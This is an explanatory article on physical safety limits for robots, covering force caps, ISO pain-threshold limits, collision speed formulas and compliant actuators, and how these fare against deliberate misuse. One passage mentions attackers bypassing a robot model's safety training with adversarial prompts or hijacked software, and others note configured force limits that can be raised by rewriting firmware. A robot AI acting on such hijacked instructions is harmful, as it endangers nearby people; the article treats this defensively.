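# Limiting the harm a robot can do through its hardware: force limits, compliant actuators, energy budgets and missing weapon mounts

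## What hardware limits are and what they are meant to stop

A hardware limit is a physical property of a robot that restricts how badly it can hurt someone. Small motors cannot push hard, a light arm carries little energy when it swings, soft covers cushion a blow, and a body without rails or bolt holes offers nowhere obvious to attach a weapon. Engineers developed most of these limits for robots that work close to people, where occasional collisions are almost certain. It is less clear how much they help when a person means to do harm, partly because some restrictions that are mistaken for hardware limits are software settings.

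Sprout, a child-sized humanoid for developers who want a robot around people, combines several of these limits. It is 1.07 m tall and weighs 22.7 kg. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics Team, 2026) describes soft outer panels, few gaps that could pinch a finger, and back-drivable motors, meaning a person can push the joints backwards by hand. The torque (turning force) at each joint is also kept low, and software caps the fingertip grip at 12 newtons, about the weight of a 1.2 kg bag of flour.

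Fauna claims only that all this lowers the risk. A similar household robot whose motors really were too weak to injure anyone by pushing could still cut someone with a kitchen knife, because the same force would land on an edge a fraction of a millimetre wide. New firmware, the low-level software that runs the motors, could raise the grip cap to whatever the gripper's motor can physically deliver. Bigger motors would raise that physical limit too, but whoever installed them would need motors that fit the joints, a battery that can power them and a frame that can withstand the load.

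### Injury as energy passed to the body

The reasoning behind weak motors and light arms goes back to research on accidents. William Haddon, a physician who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in Washington, concluded that energy is the necessary cause of injuries, as a parasite is of malaria. His *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) credits the psychologist James Gibson with first publishing, in 1961, the idea that a living body is harmed only through an exchange of energy, which may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Moving objects are "vehicles" that carry mechanical energy to the body, and a swinging robot arm is one of them.

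Whether energy injures someone depends on how quickly it reaches the body as well as how much there is. Astronauts take on huge amounts of mechanical energy during launch without harm, because the transfer is slow enough to keep the forces on their bodies below the level that injures. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, give Haddon's rule that damage follows when energy arrives in quantities or at rates that the body cannot withstand. A robot designer can therefore reduce the energy by lowering the robot's mass and speed, or slow its delivery with padding and springs. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so Sprout carries about 11 joules when walking at 1 metre per second, while an 80 kg humanoid at the same pace carries 40.

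Haddon listed ten general strategies against hazards, and hardware limits on robots fall under several of them: creating less of the hazard, changing the rate at which it is released, and changing its basic qualities (his example is a roadside pole that breaks away when a car hits it). He also ranked protective measures by how much people must do for them to work. In his experience, "passive" measures, which work without anyone doing anything, had done far better than "active" ones, which need continued cooperation. A weak motor is passive because it doesn't rely on the bystander staying alert or the operator remembering a setting.

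Haddon meant the ten strategies to cover weapons as well as accidents, and the physics of a blow is the same whether or not anyone intended it. The case for passive measures applies less well to deliberate harm, because it rests on the observation that people forget and neglect things, which doesn't describe someone who sets out to defeat a protection.

Limits on a robot's own force and energy also do not address injuries caused by energy from other sources. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* warns that Stretch, a wheeled research robot with a telescoping arm, could turn a knob and release gas from a stove. Turning the knob takes very little force, and the energy of a fire or explosion would come from the gas, so capping the robot's strength would not reduce it.

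### Design first, then guards, then warnings

Machine designers work to a fixed order of measures that gives the same priority to built-in protection. It comes from ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine safety, whose 2010 text Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces. The designer lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and then works through three steps:

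1. Inherently safe design: remove the hazard, or reduce the risk, by changing the machine itself. For a robot arm this could mean smaller motors or rounded edges.
2. Safeguarding: for whatever hazard is left, put up a guard such as a fence, or a protective device such as a sensor that stops the arm when somebody comes near.
3. Information for use: warn people about the remaining risk through labels, signals and manuals.

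ISO (2003), an earlier edition, justified this order on the grounds that measures inherent to the machine are likely to stay effective, whereas experience had shown that even good safeguards may fail, people may violate them, and users may not follow instructions. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps all three kinds of measure.

Under ISO 12100, designers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". This definition easily covers a worker who reaches past a guard to clear a jam, but it is a poor fit for a buyer who mounts a gun on a robot. People have already armed robots sold for civilian use, so one could argue that this behaviour is predictable too, but the standard's stated purpose is to help designers make machines that are safe for their intended use.

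The standard's measure of risk also suits accidents better than attacks. It combines the probability of harm with its severity, and designers estimate the probability partly from accident history. An attacker picks the time and the target, so past accident rates are little help in predicting what will happen. The severity estimate still applies, because an arm that can deliver only a few joules has that limit whoever is giving the commands. This is the best argument for using hardware limits against deliberate harm, but it holds only while the arm is unmodified and carries nothing sharp.

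### Built-in limits, configured limits and bans

Three parts of a robot matter most for hardware limits. An actuator is the motor, gearing and any spring that together move a joint. The end effector is the gripper, hand or tool at the end of an arm. The payload interface is everything through which a user can attach equipment: rails, bolt holes, power sockets and data connections. Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* describes examples of the last two on its four-legged robot Spot. The gripper clamps with up to 130 newtons, more than ten times Sprout's cap, and has an accessory port that supplies 50 watts of power and a fast data link.

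A built-in limit comes from a robot's physical parts, through motor size, gearing or mass, so raising it means changing the parts. ABB's small collaborative robot YuMi relies mainly on such limits. ABB's *FAQ* attributes YuMi's limited power and force to lightweight arms, rounded edges, soft padding and a low payload, and says the robot has no safety-rated supervision of its torque. With software collision detection added, ABB considers irreversible injury impossible, except that the gripper fingers could injure an eye. The company also tells customers to keep sharp edges off grippers, fingers and fixtures, so its safety claim depends on what is fitted to the end of the arm.

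A configured limit is a value in software, firmware or settings, which somebody can change without touching the parts. Many robots have both kinds of limit on the same joint, and the two can be far apart. Most of Stretch's joints are weak by design, with gearing of only about 5:1. The lift that carries the arm up and down is stronger. In theory it can push with more than 200 newtons, but in practice a software function halts it when the force passes a threshold. That threshold is the relevant limit in an accident, but somebody who rewrites the software could get the full force.

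A light body and soft skin don't guarantee a low built-in limit on force either. 1X's home robot NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft polymer body, but according to The Robot Report, it can lift about 70 kg. Holding up that weight takes nearly 700 newtons. The softness should still help in a bump.

Sellers can also impose a contractual ban, in which the buyer promises not to arm the robot or use it to hurt people. The ban doesn't change the machine, so it works only if the seller finds out about a breach and can respond by withholding updates, spare parts or support, or by winning in court. A thief hasn't agreed to the ban, and a second-hand buyer may not have either.

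### Four situations

These restrictions fail under different conditions. Repurposing a robot means using or altering it to harm people when its maker did not sell it for that. Repurposing can take three forms, and ordinary accidents are a fourth case to consider.

| Situation | Example | Built-in limits | Configured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident with an unmodified robot | The arm swings into a passer-by | Hold | Hold, unless a fault disables them |
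| Unmodified robot given a harmful task | The robot opens a gas tap, or stabs with a knife in its gripper | Hold, but may not matter | Hold, but may not matter |
| Changed software or settings | Someone raises the force threshold | Hold | Gone |
| Changed or added parts | Someone fits larger motors, or bolts on a blade | Gone for the parts in question | May hold, but new parts can bypass them |

A knife appears in two of the rows because the robot can hold it in its gripper, which requires no modification, or have it bolted to its wrist as an added part. Hello Robot warns that Stretch "can become very dangerous" in either case.

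The table is only roughly in order of increasing difficulty. Taping an object to a robot takes less skill than replacing firmware on a product whose maker has locked it. Stretch is among the most open to modification. It ships with conservative speed and force settings, but Hello Robot tells buyers that they can modify both the hardware and the software, and that doing so could let the robot move at unsafe speeds and apply unsafe forces. Sprout's safety functions run on embedded processors separate from the computer that developers program, which is meant to keep system limits in force when an application malfunctions. This separation is good protection against bugs, but it protects against deliberate changes only to the extent that the embedded processors are hard to reprogram.

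### Hazards that involve little force

The second row of the table matters more as robots become able to do more things on request. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues this for robots that take instructions in ordinary language and carry out open-ended tasks. Robotics has traditionally treated safety as keeping out of a set of unsafe physical states. A force limit fits this approach because every state with contact force above some value counts as unsafe, and the controller can check for it. But a robot told to clean a kitchen could mix bleach with ammonia. It could also give a toddler whole blueberries, which are a choking risk, or drape a blanket over an electric heater. These acts need only gentle forces and are dangerous because of what the objects are and how they are used, so a limit on force or speed would not prevent them.

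The same holds for deliberate misuse, which in their account ranges from a user idly testing which requests the robot will accept to an attacker crafting instructions to cause targeted damage. The more skills a robot has, the more of them someone can abuse. Hardware limits do not much reduce the number of skills open to abuse unless they also remove useful ones, because a robot that can cook has to be able to handle knives and heat.

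Sinha and colleagues also argue that "robot hardware sets the ceiling for any software-based implementations of safety". They mean mainly that software cannot act on what the robot cannot sense or physically do. A robot without a sense of smell, for instance, will serve spoiled milk however good its software is. This ceiling limits how safe good software can make a robot. Weak motors serve a different purpose, which is to limit the damage that bad software can do. Sinha and colleagues touch on this too when they credit soft materials and mechanically safe designs with reducing the consequences of control failures.

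Sinha and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safety can move out of software and into hardware altogether. They want this because attackers can get around a model's safety training with adversarial prompts or by compromising the software. The hardware they have in mind authenticates sensor data, detects spoofed inputs or registers tampering. They do not discuss force caps in this context, but the same reason applies to them, since a prompt cannot make a motor stronger. Tamper detection might reveal that somebody had changed the robot's settings or parts, while a small motor would limit the force a hijacked robot could use even if nobody had physically tampered with it. Neither would stop an unaltered robot from mixing bleach and ammonia.

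### What the engineering literature covers

Most engineering work on physical safety concerns the first row of the table, the accident with an unmodified robot. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) describes two traditional approaches, which are to prevent unintended contact or, where contact is unavoidable or part of the task, to keep the robot's forces within a safe range. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) traces the data behind such ranges to experiments on pain and injury, mostly with cadavers and other stand-ins for the living body, plus some volunteers. Results from such experiments shaped the contact limits in today's robot standards. The collisions the paper classifies are unintended ones, such as a blow to someone with or without room to move away,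 or a fall to the ground afterwards.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, yielding on contact and coping with falls and hardware faults. Fewer deal with cybersecurity, where one would expect to find studies that consider an attacker. This is only indirect evidence of how often studies consider deliberate harm, because Sárosi sorted them by topic.

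The industry is also focused on accidents, especially falls. Makers of humanoids told reporters in the summer of 2026 that they knew of no case of a humanoid seriously hurting or killing anyone, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. But few humanoids worked among people at the time, and some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). An ISO panel is studying what happens when a robot of that size loses its balance, and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

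## How force limits are set and measured

Most limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person come from measurements of pain. They apply in an operating mode called power and force limiting, in which a robot may touch people as long as contact force and pressure stay under set values for each part of the body. The best-known values go back to a study of volunteers in Mainz, Germany. Engineers use a simple collision model to convert these values into speed limits for the robot.

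### The pain study at Mainz

The Mainz study *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) was the first to measure pain thresholds across the whole body in a standard way. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, funded it. The researchers pressed a square plunger with rounded edges, about 1.9 cm² in area, against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The volunteers were 18 to 66 years old; 57 were men, and 40 worked in the metal industry.

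A machine raised the force by 5 newtons per second at most points and by 2 at the temple, jaw and neck. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure turned into just noticeable pain, and the machine withdrew its plunger. The researchers repeated this three times at each point. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, and the feet because factory workers wear safety shoes.

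DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that thresholds varied widely between people. At the jaw muscle the median was 15 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain by 9 newtons and another tenth only above 26. At the tip of the index finger the median was 58 newtons, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 35 to 102. Women had lower thresholds than men, and metalworkers mostly had higher ones than everyone else. Some people declined to take part because they feared pain. Muttray and colleagues thought this acceptable because they expected workers who use such robots to be less anxious too, but that argument would be weaker for a robot in a home.

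The pain threshold proved to be a conservative limit for avoiding injury. The team made 12,047 measurements and found 16 small bruises, in ten people. They concluded that a squeeze at the pain threshold is safe for healthy people, but warned against assuming the same for people who are ill.

This evidence applies better to accidents than to deliberate attacks. Every volunteer could stop the press immediately, so the study doesn't show what the same force does when a robot applies it for ten minutes. Bruises appeared only after the plunger had pressed the same point more than once, which suggests that damage builds up with repetition. An attacker could also aim for the throat or the eyes, where the team took no measurements.

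### From pain thresholds to a standard

In 2016 ISO, the international standards body, published limits based partly on this work in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) explains that the ISO committee took the pressure limits from the distribution of values measured at Mainz. The committee chose the 75th percentile, so about three quarters of the volunteers had felt pain at or below the limit. The limits should prevent injury, but contact at the limit would hurt many people.

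The force limits come from more varied sources. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the specification's thresholds both to Mainz and to older recommendations from the German accident insurers. The force limits are meant for blunt contact over a wider area than the plunger's, so they can be far higher than the forces that caused pain at Mainz. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, more than four times the median pain threshold at the jaw muscle. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German institute for factory automation, described the specification's limits as provisional because the ISO committee had no complete set of verified values when it published them.

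ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. Transient contact is a blow lasting less than half a second, from which the body can recoil. Quasi-static contact is a sustained squeeze that traps the body, for example between the robot's arm and a table. For most of the body, the limits for transient contact are twice those for quasi-static contact, on the grounds that tissue tolerates short loads better. The standard does not allow these higher limits for the skull, forehead or face.

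| Body region (point for the pressure limit) | Force in a squeeze | Force in a blow | Pressure in a squeeze | Pressure in a blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² | 240 N/cm² |
| Hand (back, non-dominant side) | 140 N | 280 N | 190 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² |
| Thigh (muscle) | 220 N | 440 N | 250 N/cm² | 500 N/cm² |

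ISO sells the specification, but DGUV lists biomechanical limits in the annex to an information sheet on collaborative robots.

A contact has to satisfy both the force limit and the pressure limit. If a hard, flat part strikes the breastbone and spreads its force evenly, the pressure limit is stricter for contact areas below about 1.2 cm², and the force limit is stricter for larger areas. The pressure limit therefore matters most for corners, tools and other narrow parts.

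In 2025 ISO moved this material into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as sold, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 1 that most of the specification went into Part 2 because working alongside people depends on the application, not on the robot alone. The new text drops the term "collaborative robot" for the same reason. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots had raised the problem years earlier in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, where she asked whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife makes an acceptable collaborative application.

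According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried the contact limits over unchanged into an annex of Part 2. Better data existed by then. Fraunhofer IFF had finished three studies of pain thresholds in 2019 and considered them sufficient for a verified set of limits for both squeezes and blows. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han and colleagues (2024) struck 37 young adults with two differently shaped impactors. This gives thresholds for blows directly, so they don't have to be estimated by doubling a figure for squeezes.

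The old numbers now carry more legal weight. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can therefore presume that its product meets the safety requirements they cover in EU machinery law.

### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A robot can stop pushing once it detects that it has trapped somebody. In a quick blow, the force peaks before the robot can react, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it makes contact. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the permitted speed from a model with two masses and a spring.

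The first mass, m_R, is the robot's effective mass, which is the mass a person feels at the point of contact. The second, m_H, is the effective mass of the body part. The spring between them stands for the flesh and has stiffness k. The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest but free to move. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation in full:

1. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).
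2. Comparing the kinetic energy before contact with the kinetic energy at this moment gives a loss of ½μv², where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R). The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses.
3. The spring now holds the missing energy. A spring that pushes back with force F stores E = F²/2k.
4. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k gives the peak force, F = v√(kμ). The highest permitted speed is therefore v = F_max / √(kμ).

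A robot with an effective mass of 6 kg that hits someone in the chest reaches the ISO/TS 15066 force limit at about 0.78 metres per second, a slow walking pace. ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit for a blow to the chest at 280 newtons, and gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness k of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass μ of the robot and chest is 1 / (1/40 + 1/6), or about 5.2 kg, so √(kμ) is about 361. Dividing 280 by 361 gives the speed. At the moment of greatest force, the chest is compressed by about 11 mm and stores 1.6 joules.

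In this model, speed affects force more than mass does, because force rises in direct proportion to speed but only with the square root of the reduced mass. Halving the robot's effective mass to 3 kg would raise the permitted speed only from 0.78 to 1.06 metres per second.

ISO's derivation of the limit treats the collision as perfectly inelastic, meaning that the tissue absorbs all the lost energy. Critics have objected that real collisions are not like that. Zanella and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect the limit, because the load on the tissue peaks before any rebound begins.

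They do criticize how the specification treats trapped body parts. For a squeeze, it halves the force limit but keeps the same model, in which the body can still recoil. A hand pinned to a table cannot recoil, so it is more realistic to treat its effective mass, m_H, as infinite. For the chest and the 6 kg robot, this change lowers the permitted speed only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.36 metres per second. For the hand, which has an effective mass of 0.6 kg when free to move, it lowers the permitted speed much more, from about 0.69 to about 0.21 metres per second.

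The robot's effective mass is also hard to estimate. ISO/TS 15066 allows a simple estimate: the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. The true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. An outstretched arm feels much heavier to someone it hits end-on than to someone it hits sideways. Zanella and colleagues note that the simple estimate is often too cautious, but that in some poses it underestimates the mass and permits an unsafe speed.

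Limits calculated for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, show how much these choices matter. With the effective mass worked out for each pose, the limits allow the arm to hit a free-standing person's chest at an average of 1.55 metres per second, but the face at only 0.22. A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit has to keep to the limit for the face. If the shortcut for mass is also used, that limit falls to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the arm might also trap someone. An arm that slow is of limited use in a factory, so operators have a commercial reason to argue for a looser limit, or to set one.

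### Collisions in the laboratory

The model leaves out much, including friction, flexible joints and the action of the motors during the collision. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* by crashing three robots into a force gauge 2,250 times. Two were arms designed to work near people, the 33.5 kg UR10e from Universal Robots and the 22.3 kg KUKA LBR iiwa. The third was an ordinary industrial arm, the KUKA Cybertech, which weighs about 255 kg. The gauge imitated the back of a hand, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The team bolted it down to represent a trapped hand, or mounted it on a sliding 5.3 kg carriage to represent a free one.

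The formula overestimated the force of blows against the free carriage. With the shortcut for robot mass, it predicts that the UR10e would reach the 280-newton limit at about 0.52 metres per second. In the tests, the carriage moved out of the way, and the arm stayed under the limit even at 0.7 metres per second. The Cybertech also stayed under the limit at up to 0.6 metres per second, with no padding or collision detection.

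Results for the trapped hand were less reassuring. For the first half-second of contact, the formula allows the UR10e to move at up to 0.26 metres per second. With its loosest safety preset and no padding, the arm roughly matched this at two of the three positions tested. At the third, it exceeded 280 newtons even at 0.2 metres per second, the slowest speed tested. The specification's stricter limit for contact longer than half a second lowers the permitted speed to 0.13 metres per second. That may well be slow enough, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the team did not test speeds that low.

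One likely reason for the mismatch is that the motors do not switch off at the moment of contact. Svarny and colleagues used the force recordings to estimate the apparent mass behind each impact. In some slow collisions, the UR10e's apparent mass was 60 kg, while its calculated effective mass was 12.5 kg. They suggest that the arm's dynamics and controller account for the difference.

Haninger and Surdilovic (2018), in *Bounded Collision Force by the Sobolev Norm*, point to another omission, the inertia of the robot's motors, which a stiff joint passes on to whatever the arm hits. In their simulations, this inertia raised a bound on the peak force by about 50% compared with an arm without motors. Controlling the torque at the joint removed much of the increase.

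Svarny and colleagues fitted the robots with AIRSKIN, a commercial soft cover made of air-filled pads, and disconnected the pads' sensors so that they acted only as cushions. The pads lowered the peak force of a blow by 40% on the UR10e, 45% on the iiwa and 46% on the Cybertech. A pad stores energy that would otherwise go into the flesh. At the stiffness the team assumed, a pad fully compressed by 16 mm stores about 0.38 joules, while a hand at the 280-newton limit stores 0.52. Adding the pad's energy to the formula raises the UR10e's permitted speed against a trapped hand from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second, and it made the predictions more accurate.

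In squeezes, passive padding lowered the peak force by only 6% on the UR10e at its loosest preset, compared with 26 to 32% on the iiwa, depending on how the robot was set to stop. Once the padding is fully compressed, it can't absorb any more as the arm keeps pushing.

### How a robot keeps to the limit

Once a squeeze has begun, the robot must detect it and stop. The cheapest detector is the motor. Its torque rises with the current, so the controller can compare the measured current with the current expected for that movement and treat an unexplained difference as a collision. More expensive arms measure torque directly. The iiwa has a torque sensor in every joint, and Svarny and colleagues set it to stop when outside forces produced more than 10 newton-metres of torque. A sensing skin reacts even earlier. The pads at the point of impact needed 2 newtons or less to register a touch, although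 some nearby spots needed up to 8.

The robot then makes a protective stop. It may cut power to the motors at once and let the brakes stop the arm, use the motors to slow the arm and then cut power, or come to rest with the power still on. When the skin on the UR10e triggered the robot's emergency stop, the peak force in a squeeze was 56% lower than with the bare arm. When it triggered a milder stop, the peak force was 10% lower. For blows, a skin that triggered a stop did no better than the same skin used only as padding, because the force peaked before the arm could react. Protection against a blow therefore has to come from low speed, low mass and padding, while protection against a squeeze depends heavily on software and sensors.

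Svarny and colleagues also tested the iiwa with its torque-based stop switched off and its skin not set to trigger a stop. Even at low speeds, the force on the trapped gauge exceeded 500 newtons, the most the gauge could measure. The arm is designed for contact with people and has a rated payload of only 7 kg. The 140-newton limit that makes it acceptable next to a worker is a configured setting, and its built-in limit is at least three and a half times as high.

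The robot's maker supplies the possible settings, and the integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job, chooses among them after a risk assessment. The UR10e comes with four presets. The second strictest limits force at the tool to 120 newtons, tool speed to 0.75 metres per second and power to 200 watts. The loosest allows 250 newtons, 5 metres per second and 1,000 watts. ISO 10218-1:2025 adds requirements for setting safety parameters and for cybersecurity. A later section covers how well such settings resist deliberate changes.

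A good integrator then measures the result with a gauge like the one in the experiments. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* (Vincent and Dossogne, 2021) describes an ISO project to standardise these measurements. Svarny and colleagues regard on-site measurement as indispensable because the force changed with the arm's position, the direction of the blow and the stop settings. The certified safe speed therefore applies only to the robot, tool and job that were tested, and fitting a new gripper invalidates it.

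### Robots that are weak by design

Until 2025, the standard applied the same requirements to every industrial robot, whatever its size. ISO 10218-1:2025 now puts very weak robots in Class I and leaves the vast majority in Class II. An IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee describes Class I robots as ones that by reasonable judgement pose no significant hazard because of how they are built. They don't need close monitoring because their force, speed and mass are low.

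In return, Class I robots can have simpler controls. Machine designers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e. The older rules called for level d in all cases, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Class I usually needs only level b, which means less than one per 100,000 hours. The reasoning is that a failure matters less if the robot can do little harm. To stop makers from understating the force, ISO 10218-1:2025 includes a mandatory test method for the maximum force each arm can exert.

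This class is the most useful idea in the standard for limiting deliberate misuse, because its test covers what the arm can do. An ordinary collaborative application only has to show what the arm does while its safety functions are working. But the class was created to reduce paperwork for small machines, and it doesn't push makers of stronger ones to use smaller motors.

### Safe forces and useful forces

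Many everyday tasks need little force. US accessibility rules, for example, cap the force needed to open an ordinary interior door at 5 pounds (22 newtons), well below every limit in the table. Lifting takes more force, which gives makers good reason to fit stronger motors. The rated payloads of the iiwa and the UR10e, 7 and 12.5 kg, weigh 69 and 123 newtons. The Cybertech's 20 kg payload weighs 196 newtons, more than the limit for a sustained squeeze on the chest.

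Leverage lets a robot arm push with much more force than the weight it can lift at a distance. A joint that can hold 12.5 kg at 1.3 metres needs about 160 newton-metres of torque for the load alone. If the arm folds so that the contact point is 0.4 metres from the joint, the same torque can push with 400 newtons. An arm that reaches far and lifts a useful weight will therefore tend to exceed the pain limits somewhere in its workspace, unless software prevents it.

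The limits are harder to apply when a robot helps a person to stand. A 70 kg person presses down with nearly 690 newtons, so a robot that carries a third of that load exerts about 230 newtons, more than any limit for a squeeze in the table. The person may still be comfortable, because a broad pad can spread the load to less than 1 newton per square centimetre. The force limits assume unwanted contact in which a robot traps someone, and they make little sense for contact that the person wants. Zanella and colleagues point out that current standards contain little guidance on sustained contact of this kind, where the risks are strain and overuse.

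A care or household robot strong enough to support an adult cannot also have a built-in force limit near the pain threshold. It could have weak arms for delicate work and a separate strong lift, which would confine the danger to one mechanism. If it uses the same arms for everything, only its settings keep their force low in other tasks.

### Robots outside the standard

Such robots are outside ISO 10218. ISO (2025) excludes several uses from Part 2, including military and law-enforcement work, healthcare, lifting or transporting people, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 also doesn't cover the hazards that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. The standard is written for workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone near the robot is a working adult. The Mainz study likewise tested healthy adults, so neither covers children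 or frail people.

ISO 10218 does not require makers of home humanoids or four-legged patrol robots to use the limits, but they still can, and may want to, since few other numbers are available. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO 21260* describes a draft of a wider standard, with contact thresholds for many kinds of machine, including care, domestic and flying robots. The draft groups contacts by how often they happen and measures them by the energy they transfer as well as by force.

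## Compliant and back-drivable actuators

In many robot arms, much of the effective mass in the collision formula comes from the motors, which spin far faster than the arm and are therefore hard to stop. Several kinds of actuator keep most of this mass out of a collision, either by putting a spring between the motor and the arm or by using very little gearing. They can make accidental blows milder, though crash tests showed less benefit from joint springs than early calculations suggested. They do much less to limit how hard a robot can push.

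### Why a geared motor hits hard

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so most robot joints need gears. With gearing of N:1, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets about N times the motor's torque. Gearing also makes the arm harder to stop. If a collision slows the joint, the rotor (the spinning part of the motor) has to slow by N times as much, which takes N times the torque. The gears multiply that torque by N again at the joint. A rotor with inertia J therefore resists at the joint as if its inertia were N²J, which engineers call its reflected inertia.

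A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², about that of a 200-gram disc 6 cm across, reflects 1 kg·m² at the joint behind 100:1 gearing but only 0.0036 kg·m² behind 6:1 gearing. Dividing the reflected inertia by the square of the distance from the joint gives the rotor's share of the effective mass in a collision. Half a metre from the joint, that share is 4 kg with the high gearing, twenty times the disc's own mass, and 0.014 kg with the low gearing.

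An energy calculation gives the same answer. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second half a metre from the joint, the joint turns at 2 radians per second. Behind 100:1 gearing, the rotor spins at 200 radians per second, about 1,900 revolutions per minute, and has 2 joules of kinetic energy, the same as a 4 kg mass moving at 1 metre per second.

If the structure of the arm has an effective mass of 2 kg, its total effective mass in a collision could be 6 kg with high gearing or 2 kg with low gearing. By the collision formula, switching to the low gearing would cut the peak force on a head of about 4 kg that is free to move by only about a quarter.

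High gearing also multiplies the motor's friction, so somebody pinned by a highly geared arm may be unable to push it away even with the power off. But low gearing needs a bigger motor. To get the same torque at the joint through 6:1 gears, the motor has to produce almost 17 times as much torque, and a bigger rotor has more inertia. Low gearing is still worthwhile, because even with 17 times the rotor inertia, the joint would reflect only 0.06 kg·m², equivalent to 0.24 kg at half a metre.

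### Springs, second motors and low gearing

A series elastic actuator has a spring between the gearbox and the arm. Researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory proposed it in the 1990s, when the usual advice was to make joints as stiff as possible. When something strikes the arm, the spring deflects before the rotor changes speed. The spring also serves as a force sensor, since the force in it is its stiffness times its deflection, and deflection is easy to measure.

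MIT's test version had 66:1 gearing and a steel spring that twisted about 8 degrees under a load of 5 newton-metres. The rotor and spring had a natural frequency of about 7 hertz, and the joint behaved like the spring alone when disturbances were much faster than that. But the motor has to wind up the spring before the arm exerts any force, so the joint is slower to push hard, and the arm tends to oscillate around its target. NASA's humanoid Valkyrie has series elastic joints, which protect both the robot and whatever it bumps into.

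Farajtabar and Charbonneau point out that the stiffness of such a spring is fixed while the robot is running. A variable stiffness actuator can change it during a movement, so the joint can be stiff while the arm starts and stops, when precision matters, and soft in the fast middle part, when a collision would do the most damage. One design copies the muscles around an elbow. Two motors pull on the joint from opposite sides through springs that stiffen as they stretch. If one motor pulls harder than the other, the joint turns, and if both pull harder, it stiffens. Ordinary springs would not work because their stiffness doesn't change as they stretch.

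Researchers at the University of Pisa built a three-jointed arm this way, using pairs of inflatable artificial muscles that need a supply of compressed air. Farajtabar and Charbonneau describe another approach, in which small motors adjust the stiffness of the arm's links. In impact tests, the design significantly reduced head acceleration. Designs of this kind usually need a second motor per joint, take up more room and are harder to control. They also protect less well against misuse than a fixed spring does, because the controller sets the stiffness within the range the hardware allows. Somebody who takes over the software can therefore make the arm stiff and fast at the same time.

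Zinn, Khatib and colleagues (2002), at Stanford, divided the work differently. A large motor at the base of the robot drives the joint through a spring and supplies the slow, heavy forces, such as those needed to hold up a load. A small motor, rigidly connected at the joint, makes the quick corrections for which the spring is too slow. The spring separates the arm from the large motor's inertia, and the arm doesn't carry that motor's weight. The design needs two motors per joint and a transmission running up from the base. The large motor can still deliver its full torque once it has wound up the spring, so the design doesn't weaken the arm.

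The MIT Cheetah, a four-legged running robot, gets its compliance from low gearing, which engineers often call quasi-direct drive. Wensing, Wang and colleagues call it proprioceptive actuation in *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, because the controller can work out the force at the foot from the motor's current. This is possible because there is so little friction and inertia between motor and foot. According to MIT Biomimetic Robotics Lab's *Optimal Actuator Design*, the team chose motor size and gear ratio together to get the most faithful force control within a fixed actuator weight. The main drawback is heat, because low gearing multiplies the motor's torque only slightly, so the motor draws a large current to hold up a load even when the robot is standing still.

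Wensing and colleagues devised the impact mitigation factor to compare leg designs. For a blow along one direction, it equals 1 − m_free/m_locked, where m_free is the effective mass at the foot when the joints can turn and m_locked is the effective mass when they are locked. A leg whose joints no outside force could turn would score 0, and one that gave way without resistance would score 1. A robot with an effective mass at the foot of 30 kg with its joints locked and 3 kg with them free would score 0.9.

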